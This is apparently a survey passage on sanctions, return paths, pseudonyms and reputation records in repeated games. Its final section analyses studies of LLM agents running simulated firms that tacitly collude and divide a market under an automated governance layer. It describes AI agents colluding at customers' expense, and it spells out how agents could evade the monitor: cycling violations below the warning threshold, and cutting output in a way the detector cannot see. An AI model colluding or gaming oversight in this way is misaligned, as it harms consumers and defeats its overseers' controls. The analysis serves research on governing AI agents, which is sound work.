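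In larger groups, a few members might strike a deal that excludes the rest. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suit games with more than two players. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) propose a framework for deterring coalitions through promises and punishments that depend on past behaviour. The threat of expulsion is similarly doubtful when the remaining members would rather keep the group at full size, but *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that it can still be effective.

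### When a firm will return to compliance

The classic treatment of failure to restore is Scholz (1984), *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. He describes an "enforcement dilemma" in which a firm can comply or evade, and a regulatory agency can enforce flexibly or insist on the letter of the law. His illustration draws loosely on two air pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and an agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In the other, the two sides fought in court. The table gives the firm's annual payoff in millions of dollars and the agency's in tons of pollution prevented.

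| | Flexible enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm −2, agency 100 | Firm −4, agency 125 |
| Firm evades | Firm −1, agency 50 | Firm −3, agency 75 |

In a single encounter, the firm does better by evading and the agency by being strict, whatever the other does. Scholz proposes that the agency instead play tit-for-tat, being strict with a firm that evaded in the last round and flexible with one that complied.

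A firm that has just evaded will face strict enforcement in the next round whatever it does. To return, it has to comply during that round, at a cost of 4 instead of 3. If it puts this off by a round, it pays 4 in the following round instead of 2. Returning now therefore costs 1 and saves 2 a round later, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2. Let t be the firm's payoff from evading under flexible enforcement, r from complying under it, p from evading under strict enforcement and s from complying under it. The firm prefers returning to evading for good if

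δ > (p − s)/(r − s).

The firm might also alternate between evading and complying. To rule out every such plan, Scholz requires the discount factor δ to exceed both (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p), which each equal 0.5 in the example. He estimates that an average industrial firm has a discount factor of about 0.8, based on a cost of capital of 18 to 20 per cent, so the firm should return to compliance. Because the payoffs are partly hypothetical, the comparison illustrates the method but is not evidence about real firms.

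The estimate of 0.8 also assumes that a round lasts a year. Scholz treats a round as the time the agency needs to find out what the firm did. If that takes three years, δ is 0.8³, or 0.51, and the firm is barely willing to return. If it takes four, δ is 0.41 and the firm keeps evading. An agency that is slow to notice renewed compliance can therefore unintentionally remove the incentive to return.

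### When the agency will let it return

Strict enforcement against a complying firm is the agency's best outcome, at 125 tons. The agency therefore gains while the firm serves its round under strict enforcement, as the injured player does during penance, and has no reason to waive the sanction. The danger is that it will continue strict enforcement after the round ends.

If the agency stays strict for one extra round, it gains 25 tons. Suppose the firm responds by evading until the agency has been flexible for a round. The agency then gets 50 tons instead of 100 in its first flexible round, so ending strict treatment on time is better if the agency's own δ is at least 0.5. The threshold is the same if the agency stays strict for good and collects 75 tons in every later round. Officials who will be judged on this year's results, or who expect to leave soon, may well have a δ below 0.5. A firm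 that expects strict treatment whatever it does will evade, because evading costs it 3 per round and complying would cost it 4.

For this to restrain the agency, the firm has to accept the strict round it deserves and retaliate only against an extra one. Plain tit-for-tat on both sides doesn't make that distinction, so a single violation could lead to endless retaliation. Both sides need to know when the sanction is due to end.

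Outside rewards can outweigh these incentives in either direction. If industry's political support for leniency is worth as much to the agency as 26 tons, the agency will always be flexible, and the firm will always evade. If groups that favour strict enforcement offer similar rewards, the agency may never be flexible, and the firm again has no reason to comply.

An agency can also exploit firms gradually. Scholz imagines an agency that oversees 100 firms and has an enforcement budget of $100 for each, but spends only $80 on a firm that complies. When 40 firms comply, it has $800 left over. If it wants to maximize compliance, it spends that money on more enforcement against all the firms. Once every firm complies, each faces the full $100 again. Yet no firm wants to evade alone, because the agency could shift a dollar of enforcement from each of the other 99 and spend $199 on it. The firms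 would do better if they resisted together, but each would rather let the others do it.

Raising the standard for compliance has a similar effect, up to a point. In another of Scholz's examples, complying costs a firm $9,400 when the agency is flexible, and the firm complies if δ is at least 0.67. If the agency demands an extra $150 worth of compliance, the threshold rises to 0.92, so a firm with a δ of 0.8 no longer complies.

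### Fines, fixed rules, logs and appeals

If the fine is paid to the injured party, that party has a reason to oppose waiving it. A fine of this kind also wastes less than penance, which lowers the two players' combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 6 to 5 for one period. If both cooperate in that period and the violator pays the other player 2.22, cheating is still unprofitable at δ = 0.9 and the combined payoff stays at 6. *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013) extends the theory of renegotiation to players who can make such payments.

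The drawback is that members can profit from false accusations. Suppose the fine is 8, and that genuine complaints succeed half the time and false ones a tenth of the time. A false complaint then brings in 0.8 on average. The governance layer can deter false complaints without discouraging genuine ones by charging members between 0.89 and 8 when their complaints fail. This range narrows as the governance layer judges complaints less accurately, and disappears when false complaints succeed as often as genuine ones. Paying part of the fine into a common fund also makes false complaints less profitable.

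Victims may instead stay silent. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies communities whose members shun anyone reported for cheating. If the shunning is permanent, a victim may prefer to cheat in turn rather than report the offence truthfully. Members can then sustain no more cooperation than each pair could enforce alone. Temporary exclusion makes victims more willing to report, so a return path can improve detection as well as help the violator.

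Another remedy is to fix the sanction and its end date in advance, as in the running example, so that officials would have to break a rule to waive or prolong the restriction. This resembles DeMarzo's assumption that anyone can insist on the original agreement, and it works only to the extent that the rules are hard to change. However, Scholz argues that limits on the discretion of US federal agencies made it harder for them to offer flexible treatment to firms that cooperated. A governance layer can avoid some of this rigidity by fixing how long sanctions last while letting officials accept different ways of complying.

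A public log lets members check whether officials kept to the rules. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that when everyone can see what happens, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken punishment by many partners. A log of judgments and payments would also expose a judge who takes a bribe to hide an unpaid judgment, the case that Milgrom and colleagues left open. To guard against both temptations, the log has to record each violation and when officials imposed, waived or lifted the sanction for it. It should also show that a restored member is in good standing, or other members may go on shunning it.

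Appeals help members whom officials refuse to restore. The restricted member that expects the governance layer to honour its payment half the time will pay only 27. If an appeal would correct four in five wrongful refusals, one period late, the member will pay up to 46.4. But violators can also use appeals to delay a sanction. In the running example, with certain detection, postponing the restriction by five periods lowers its present value from 10.26 to 6.06, which is just enough to deter a violation. With a sixth period of delay, the restriction no longer deters. Where possible, it should therefore stay in force during the appeal, and members who win should be compensated.

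### Who disciplines the enforcer

An appeal body needs its own reasons to be honest, and so does anyone who can sanction officials. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, examine where this chain can end. Their simplest model has a group of k producers and one enforcer. In each period, every producer chooses an effort x, which lowers its own payoff by x and raises everyone else's, including the enforcer's, by f(x). The enforcer can then punish a producer. A punishment that lowers the enforcer's payoff by y lowers the producer's by g(y).

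If a producer contributes too little, the enforcer punishes it once, and everybody returns to full cooperation in the next period. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop contributing for good. The enforcer therefore bears the cost of punishing to protect its share of future cooperation. The highest levels of effort and punishment that this arrangement can sustain satisfy

x = g(y) and y = kδf(x)/(1 − δ).

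The group could also add a community punishment, in which the other producers contribute nothing for one period while the violator keeps working. The table compares the two for ten producers, with δ = 0.2 and f(x) = √x. If eleven producers rely on grim trigger without an enforcer, the highest effort they can sustain is 4.

| Harm to the violator per unit of the enforcer's cost | Effort with enforcer punishment only | Effort with community punishment added |
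|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 4.62 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 25 | 10.24 |

When punishing burdens the enforcer only a little, adding the community punishment makes matters worse. It hurts the violator, but it also removes some of the future cooperation the enforcer is protecting, so the enforcer is willing to punish less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if each increase in punishment harms the violator at least as much as it harms the enforcer, the best arrangement leaves punishment to the enforcer and resumes cooperation at once. Restoring the violator promptly helps make the enforcer willing to act. When punishing burdens the enforcer heavily, the group needs both kinds of punishment.

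The community thus disciplines the enforcer, who disciplines everyone else. This also makes accidents less likely to end cooperation. If each person slips once in a hundred periods, cooperation in a group of ten that relies on grim trigger has an almost one in ten chance of collapsing in any period. With an enforcer, it collapses only if a producer slips and the enforcer then fails to respond, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

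The same threat can deter an enforcer from seizing producers' property or prolonging a sanction, as long as members can see such abuse as easily as a failure to punish. The threat weakens when members observe only some of what happens, because they have to learn both that somebody violated the rules and that the enforcer did nothing. News of both spreads more slowly than news of the violation alone.

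Renegotiation is a problem here too. After an enforcer fails to act, everyone would gain by overlooking the failure and resuming cooperation, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier work showing that a spreading collapse of this kind is not renegotiation-proof. If enforcers in their model can punish one another, cooperation stops for only one period, while the others punish the enforcer who failed. In a hierarchy, each level of enforcers can discipline the one below, and only those at the top answer to the community. Where members can easily replace an enforcer, dismissal should be more credible still, because the enforcer bears most of the loss.

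How much to rely on the community also depends on how often its members misjudge what they see. Fudenberg and Wolitzky find in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* that as errors become more common or cheating more profitable, cooperation loses value faster in a large community than in a fixed partnership. Community enforcement therefore does relatively well when stakes are low. An enforcer who can sell waivers or extort members can gain a lot by cheating, which is a reason to make a permanent body that deals with enforcers regularly the first check on them.

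## Preventing violators from escaping sanctions under a new identity

A sanction applies to a member only as long as the member keeps its identity. A suspended marketplace seller can often open another account, and a barred firm may return under a new company name. If joining is free and newcomers start in good standing, a member in the running example can violate in every period and change its name whenever the governance layer catches it. It then earns 16 per period, worth 160 in total, compared with 100 for complying.

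Let C be what a violator loses by re-entering under a new identity. A detected violator will re-enter rather than accept a larger loss, so C is the most that any sanction, even permanent exclusion, can take from it. C must therefore be at least g/(pδ), the same minimum as for a first penalty. This minimum is 13.3 when p = 0.5.

The governance layer can discourage violators from returning under a new identity by putting every newcomer on probation. Newcomers then face the same restriction as a violator, earning 4 per period with no opportunity to violate. Two periods of probation reduce the value of joining by 11.4, which is too little to deter violators, but three reduce it by 16.3, which is enough. Honest newcomers lose this amount too, so joining is worth 83.7 to them instead of 100. If δ is 0.9 only because a tenth of the members leave each period, and newcomers replace them, three periods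 of probation mean that 27 per cent of members are on probation at any time.

Free re-entry also defeats penalties that rise with repeated violations, because a new identity has no record. Violators would also get the single warning suggested earlier for newcomers again with each new name. A member might get around probation by putting a spare identity through it in advance, or by buying an established identity from someone who is leaving.

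### Cheap pseudonyms

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community could spare honest newcomers this burden. In their model, members play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and newcomers replace a share α of them each period. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each identity has done, but anyone can take a new identity for free.

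If identities were permanent, members could simply defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. If members can change names freely, a violator could come back as a newcomer. Established members therefore have to defect against newcomers in some periods, chosen by a public random signal, while the newcomers cooperate anyway.

Suppose α is 0.1. A member that cheats gains 1 and has a 0.9 chance of still being present in the next period. If newcomers then owe dues, the cheater loses 2 by having a new identity when it meets an established member, and 1 when it meets another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have exploited. The average loss is 1.9, so demanding dues in 58.5 per cent of periods is just enough to deter cheating. This reduces the average payoff from 1 to about 0.947. In general, the reduction is α/(2 − α), which increases as more members come and go.

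If nobody made mistakes, the community could demand dues only after a period in which an established member had cheated. Nobody would then cheat deliberately, and newcomers would pay nothing. But in a community of 1,000 whose members each make a mistake once in a hundred periods, only about one period in 23,000 passes without one, so newcomers would almost always owe dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large communities with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than paying dues. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under new identities. Transferring payoffs from newcomers to established members creates that difference with the least waste, because when a probation only lowers newcomers' earnings, nobody receives what they lose.

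### Fees, bonds and permanent pseudonyms

An entry fee transfers the whole amount to the governance layer, which can share it among existing members. In the running example, a fee of 13.3 is just enough to deter violators from rejoining under a new identity. However, the fee also keeps out someone who would earn 4 per period elsewhere and plans to stay for two periods, because that person gains at most 12 by joining.

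Differences in wealth cause a similar problem. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 to everyone, but money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. With the payoffs in their example, a fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and rejoining, while the poor would pay no more than 10.

A refundable bond treats honest members better because they get it back when they leave, though they still need the cash to post it. Friedman and Resnick count it as a drawback that an authority must decide who forfeits a bond, but a governance layer already makes such decisions. The governance layer should hold the bond long enough for any violation committed shortly before departure to come to light.

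Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given community. They explain the cryptography, known as blind signatures, with an envelope:

1. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary checks that she has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the pseudonym.
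3. She removes the signed pseudonym and uses it in the community.

An intermediary issues each person one pseudonym without learning which one it is. Other members distrust anyone without such a pseudonym, so everybody wants one, and honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues. The scheme fails if people can borrow each other's real identities. It is also unclear how widely one pseudonym should apply. If it covers every auction site, a cheat has fewer places to go, but an honest seller can no longer keep her lines of business separate.

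### Starting over with a new partner

Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone can see what each pseudonym has done. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) study pairs of players who know nothing about each other's past and can leave for a new partner at any time. They think the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to conceal their identities more easily than people can.

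A player who cheats and leaves escapes any punishment by the old partner. The only remaining deterrent is an unrewarding phase at the start of every new partnership, which Berker and Conitzer call hazing. In their example, two partners can each earn 4 without cooperating, 5 by cooperating partly or 8 by cooperating fully. A player who cheats gets 11 against a partial cooperator and 14 against a full cooperator. The table shows what a very patient player could average by cheating one partner after another.

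| Payoffs under the agreed plan | Most profitable time to cheat | Average per round from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, ... | First round | 14 |
| 5, 8, 8, ... | First round | 11 |
| 4, 8, 8, ... | Second round | 9 |
| 4, 5, 8, 8, ... | None is profitable | Below 8 |

Only the last plan is stable. A player that restarts loses 4 in the first round and 3 in the second, compared with the 8 it would otherwise earn. The total loss of 7 exceeds the 6 it gains by cheating a full cooperator. With discounting, the plan is stable only if δ is at least about 0.897. At 0.9, the discounted loss is 6.03, barely more than the gain.

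Berker and Conitzer prove that if any stable plan exists, the best one has a finite hazing phase, followed by its highest payoff forever. If players are patient enough, that payoff is the highest that two players can get by choosing the same action. Finding the hazing phase that loses the least payoff can be computationally hard. Each action imposes a fixed loss, and the total must exceed a threshold by as little as possible, which resembles making up an exact sum from coins of unusual denominations. Berker and Conitzer's algorithms still solve the problem quickly in practice.

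*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) lets partners play different actions, which can raise both players' payoffs. In one of its games, partners who play identical actions can earn at most 8 each, but if they take turns earning 17 and 0, each averages 8.5. Hazing must then also stop a player from collecting the 17 and leaving before its turn to earn 0.

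Fleischmann and colleagues also show which long-run arrangements hazing can support. Patient players can sustain an arrangement if, under some pair of opening actions, neither player can earn as much as the arrangement gives them on average, even by cheating. If every pair of opening actions lets one player earn more than that average, the arrangement can't be sustained, because that player would cheat in the first round with one partner after another. The hazing that gives up the least payoff may be unfair. In one game where cooperation earns each player 99, a single opening round in which one player earns 5 and the other 50 is enough to deter both from cheating.

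New partners have a reason to skip hazing. Ghosh and Ray (2023) point out in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that two partners stay honest because of the hazing they would face elsewhere. In Berker and Conitzer's example, a pair that cooperates fully from the start gains 4 and then 3 each, and neither partner wants to cheat as long as other pairs still haze. But if every pair skips hazing, starting over carries no penalty and cooperation collapses.

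Ghosh and Ray find that uncertainty about partners can solve the problem. If enough people are habitual cheats, a new pair will choose to start small, because a small test reveals a cheat before much is at stake. A governance layer that imposes probation centrally depends less on this uncertainty, provided that members cannot agree to waive probation.

### Standing among strangers

In a large group, members may rarely meet the same partner twice, so people whom a violator did not harm have to punish the violation. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) describes two ways to do this. In the first, members know only their own experience. Anyone who meets a defector defects against everybody from then on, so defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

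This threat is weak in large groups. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) explains that if each member has even a small independent chance of being someone who always defects, cooperation almost disappears once the group is large enough, however patient the members are. In a group of 1,000 with about ten habitual defectors, an eleventh makes little difference to how everyone else behaves, so a member that starts defecting loses little.

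Kandori's second way is to give each member a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to a fixed rule. The community can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. In *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) reach a similar result with status levels. In both systems, a member's new status can depend on both partners' actions and on the status each had when they met.

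The rule that lowers a member's status can also restore it. For instance, a member in bad standing might have to do one round of penance to regain good standing. A partner who defects against that member during the penance stays in good standing, because that defection counts as punishment under the rule.

To work out someone's standing from raw history, an observer would have to know whether each past defection was justified. That depends on the standing of the partner they defected against, which in turn depends on that partner's own earlier partners, and so on. A governance layer can assess standing once, after each encounter, and publish only the current status. It must also allow for errors. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note that the models of Kandori and of Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite exclude them.

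### How much a record has to contain

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a record does not need to include partners' standing if it includes their actions. Wolitzky's survey describes a simple version in which members play a prisoner's dilemma, and a member stays in good standing as long as both sides cooperated or both defected in each of its past encounters. Members in bad standing always defect. A member can defect against them without losing its good standing, because the record shows mutual defection, but it loses its standing if it defects against a cooperator.

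Under this rule, a member that cooperates also loses its good standing if its partner defects by mistake, so in practice the rule needs a way for members to regain it. Clark and colleagues allow for errors and give members in bad standing the prospect of eventually returning to good standing. When members stay for a long time and errors are rare, nearly full cooperation is possible.

A record of only a member's own actions does not show whether it defected to punish a violator or to cheat an honest partner. Suppose two members each gain 10 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gains 15 and its victim loses 25. A recorded defection must reduce a member's future payoffs by at least 5, or the member will cheat cooperators. The reduction must be at most 25, or the member will cooperate with defectors to protect its record. If a victim lost only 3, no penalty could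 satisfy both conditions.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) examines the simplest record of this kind, a count of past defections. A member is in good standing while its count is below a threshold K, and two members cooperate only if both are in good standing. Let a be the gain from cheating a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. When members stay for a long time and errors are rare, the system can support cooperation if a < l/(1 + l), and at most a share l/(1 + l) of members cooperate. In the example, a is 0.5 and l is 2.5, so the system can support cooperation among at most 71 per cent of members.

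The limit comes from members who will lose their good standing at their next recorded defection. Such a member is still supposed to defect when it meets a partner in bad standing. If it cooperated instead, it would keep its standing and, with 71 per cent of partners in good standing, could expect 2.5 more rounds of cooperation before meeting another bad partner. Those rounds are worth 25 in total, which equals what it would lose by cooperating now. If more members were in good standing, the expected gain would exceed the loss, and the member would cooperate to keep its standing.

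The 2021 paper finds that more elaborate records of a member's own actions can support almost full cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas. This sometimes requires members with certain records to cooperate even with partners who will defect against them, so that too many members don't fall into permanent bad standing.

Wolitzky describes a simpler remedy, which is to let members refuse to deal with each other. Nobody gains by refusing a partner who would cooperate, so the system can mark down a member's record for defections but not for refusals. A marketplace that uses simple ratings should therefore have members avoid violators instead of cheating them in return. Clark and colleagues give eBay as an example of a platform that shows only how a user behaved. On Airbnb, people can also look up how a user's past partners behaved.

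| System | What others must know about a member | How it regains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships with restarts | Nothing | Hazing with a new partner |
| Spreading defection | Only their own experience | No return in the basic version |
| Labels or status levels | Its current status | Whatever the status rule requires |
| Record of both sides' actions | What it did and what its partners did to it | Eventual return to good standing |
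| Count of defections | How many defections it has on record | No return |

### When to erase a record

Members who can change their names will do so whenever their record leaves them worse off than starting again. If newcomers serve a three-period probation, a governance layer gains nothing by restricting a violator for longer than three periods. Clearing the public record by the end of those three periods gives the violator a reason to keep its name, and the governance layer can keep a private file to help decide whom to inspect.

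Permanent identities allow longer records. But if members lose good standing after a fixed number of recorded defections, mistakes eventually put almost every long-standing member in bad standing, as they do under any permanent exclusion. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that erasing entries as a reward for cooperation does not raise the maximum share of cooperators in their system. It is more effective to also record what members' partners did, because members can then punish violators without damaging their own records.

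Where members enforce sanctions themselves, the governance layer should also hide when a record will clear. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see only the last T periods of each borrower's history. A borrower that defaulted exactly T periods ago is about to have a clean record and will repay to keep it clean, so lenders have no reason to refuse it a loan. This shortens the effective exclusion to T − 1 periods. The same reasoning applies to borrowers that defaulted T − 1 periods ago, and so on, until a default has no consequences.

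Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether a borrower defaulted in the last T periods, because they can no longer pick out borrowers whose records are about to clear. A governance layer can hide the same information by publishing that a member is restricted and telling only the member when the restriction ends.

Members should not control the erasure of their own records. Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies communities whose members can remove entries from their own records, and finds that longer expected membership does not always make cooperation easier. With memberships of intermediate length, some cooperation can survive if members gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, but none can if they gain more by defecting against a defector. The pattern reverses for simple records that members cannot alter, so a system that works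 with tamper-proof records may fail if violators can delete complaints.

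## Checking a complete system: sanctions on AI agents in a simulated market

A working governance layer needs a detector, a scale of sanctions and a return path, and these can fail in combination even when each looks sensible alone. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) describe a complete system in enough detail to check. It governs simulated firms run by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The rules give sanctioned firms a published way back to good standing. According to the paper, this has the effect of "making cooperation with the governance layer an equilibrium strategy".

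### A market that two firms can divide

The simulation is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each make products A and B. The first can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second has the opposite costs. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms produce, and neither firm can make more than 100 units a round.

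If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, and earns $1,800. Division brings each firm an extra $356 a round at its customers' expense. Either firm could earn $200 more for one round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival might then retaliate. If both play grim trigger, they can sustain division without an explicit agreement when the discount factor δ is at least 0.36.

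Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents quickly divided such a market, although they had no instructions to collude and could not talk to each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reused this simulated market and added governance.

### The governance graph

The rules form what the study calls a governance graph, a public list of statuses and of the permitted moves between them.

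| Status | Consequence | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Detected violation leads to a warning |
| Warning | Public notice, no payment | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a $200 minimum | Sustained recovery, or a credit |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |
| Credited | Short period of rehabilitation | Leads back to Active |

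A simple program without a language model looks for four signs of collusion: both firms change output in the same direction at once, their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominates a product, or a firm concentrates on a single product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and accepted that the program would miss some early violations.

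A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks competitive again. Spending the credit lowers its fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits, which decay over ten rounds. A firm gets no relief while concentration is above 0.65 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally, 0.54 when these firms compete, and 1 when one firm sells everything. At 0.65, one of two firms has about 77 per cent of sales.

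Before each decision, both firms read a notice that gives their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

### Results from 270 runs

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes: no governance, a written prohibition in the firms' instructions, and the graph. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels under competition. Full division scores 4, which they call severe collusion.

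| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more under it (a mean tier of 3.60, compared with 2.93 without governance).

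Under the graph, the governance layer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times and granted 30 credits, of which firms used 24. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs. It also rejected 244 suspension requests from its own program because the firms had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds. Limiting suspensions helps because each one gives the other firm a temporary monopoly worth up to $3,025 a round.

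The tiers measure how firms share out production but not how much they produce. If both firms cut all their competitive quantities by 23 per cent, each would earn $1,589 a round. That is about 40 per cent of the gain from full division, yet the run would score 0. The program might detect that the firms made the cut at the same moment, but it has no direct test for low output.

### Testing the equilibrium claim

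Competing in every round is an equilibrium with or without the graph. A firm that gave up its more expensive product while its rival kept competing would lose $356 a round even if nobody fined it. Unlike the member in the running example, who gains by violating alone, these firms gain only by violating together. The graph therefore also has to stop market division from being an equilibrium.

The study's condition for this is pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from one round of collusion, p is the probability that evidence of collusion triggers sanctions within the monitoring period, and S is the discounted cost of those sanctions. The comparison is reasonable for firms that divide the market in every round and face the same chance of a fine each time. The table shows how often collusion would have to lead to a fine for the firms to lose their whole gain.

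| Fine rate | Fine on a profit of $1,800 | Share of rounds with a fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

However, p covers several rounds and Δπ only one. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect at about round 4.9 on average. By then, firms that had divided the market from the start would have gained about $1,400 each. The first step on the ladder is a warning, and even if a first fine of $630 were certain to follow, it would recover less than half of this gain. The condition should therefore compare the sanctions with the gain from all the rounds before they begin. The condition also ignores false alarms; accounting for them would replace p with p − q.

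The firms might avoid fines altogether, because a warning carries no penalty and they can violate until they receive one. A notice from round 5 of one run puts a firm under review until round 11. Suppose both firms divide the market for four rounds, receive a warning, compete for six rounds until it expires, and then start again. If detection takes as long each time, they divide the market in 40 per cent of rounds and never pay a fine. According to another notice, even a firm that has been through rehabilitation receives only a warning for its next violation, so its earlier fines would not end the cycle.

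The form of the fines also weakens a fined firm's reason to change its output. A firm that loses 35 per cent of its profit keeps 65 per cent whatever it produces, so the most profitable output before the fine is still the most profitable afterwards. At 100 per cent, the firm keeps nothing from any output that earns at least $200, so in that round it has no reason to prefer one such output to another. The program assesses firms on the market's history, so a firm's output mainly affects its later fines. A fined firm therefore has a reason to change its conduct only if doing so will end the fines, and whether it will depends on the return path.

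A firm may be unable to complete the return path alone. If the 0.65 limit applies to both products, a firm cannot satisfy it while its rival continues to specialise. As long as the second firm makes no A, the first sells all of the A, however much B it adds. Trying to return therefore makes sense for each firm only if it expects the other to start competing again. Even then, as in the earlier probation calculation, a firm that has not yet begun its clean rounds loses the least by delaying them.

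One published notice shows a GPT-5 Mini firm that had not returned to good standing by round 25. It was still liable for a 100 per cent fine and had no clean rounds credited, although its last fine, of $1,442, was in round 11. Its rival was in good standing.

The profits also suggest that firms were not choosing best responses. By competing, the two firms would together earn $2,889 a round, or about $72,200 over 25 rounds. The notice from round 25 implies that runs lasted at least that long. Firms under the graph averaged $66,815, so they would have done better by competing from the start. The ungoverned firms earned at most 11 per cent more than they would have by competing, and less if the runs lasted 28 rounds or more. Models can evidently divide a market without making much money from it, perhaps because they also overproduce, as Lin and colleagues had noticed.

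Market division fell sharply and consistently across the three models. But if the firms had been playing an equilibrium in which everybody complies, only false alarms would have led to sanctions. The program was designed to avoid false alarms, yet it took enforcement action in nine runs out of ten, which suggests that the firms kept violating the rules and reacted to the consequences.

### What might have reduced the collusion

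The firms may have been reacting to the notices more than to the fines. Each notice included the instruction to "diversify across commodities", which is close to an instruction to score well on the collusion tier. The written prohibition also listed specialisation as an offence, but it didn't include a firm's status or instructions on what to do next. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

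The comparison also cannot show what the return path contributed, because all the runs under the graph included one and none of the others did. While choosing the parameters, the researchers varied the fines, the timing and number of credits, and how long fine levels persisted, but their main results compare only the three complete regimes. A direct test would run the same graph with and without the return path. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls for experiments that vary how agents can repair their standing, and argues that sanctions should be proportional and reversible. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions.

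An experiment with hidden penalties gives some evidence that financial penalties can change agents' behavior even when the agents aren't told about them. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57 under the instructions that produced the higher prices. A warning about monitoring lowered this to 0.24. When a regulator instead deducted expected damages from their profits without warning them, the index fell to 0.08. The agents saw only the resulting profit, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. Each treatment had only seven runs, so the difference between the effects of the warning and the deduction is uncertain.

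Garra's deduction grew with the amount a firm had overcharged, so a firm could reduce the deduction by lowering its price. A deduction set as a percentage of total profit lacks this property. The idea comes from a 2005 model of cartels by Joseph Harrington (not the Harrington who modelled inspections), in which fixed fines leave the long-run cartel price unchanged but damages lower it.

Fines can also be too small. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on a similar pricing game between two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a third copy acting as a warden that set the fines. The profit index, where 0 is again competition and 1 is monopoly, fell from 0.44 without fines to 0.39 with them, well within the margin of error. The fines usually took a few per cent of profit, while the unfined firms earned about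 18 per cent of theirs from collusion. The paper contrasts this result with the larger effect in the Cournot study. The experiment tested the general idea on another model, but it used neither the graph nor its return path.

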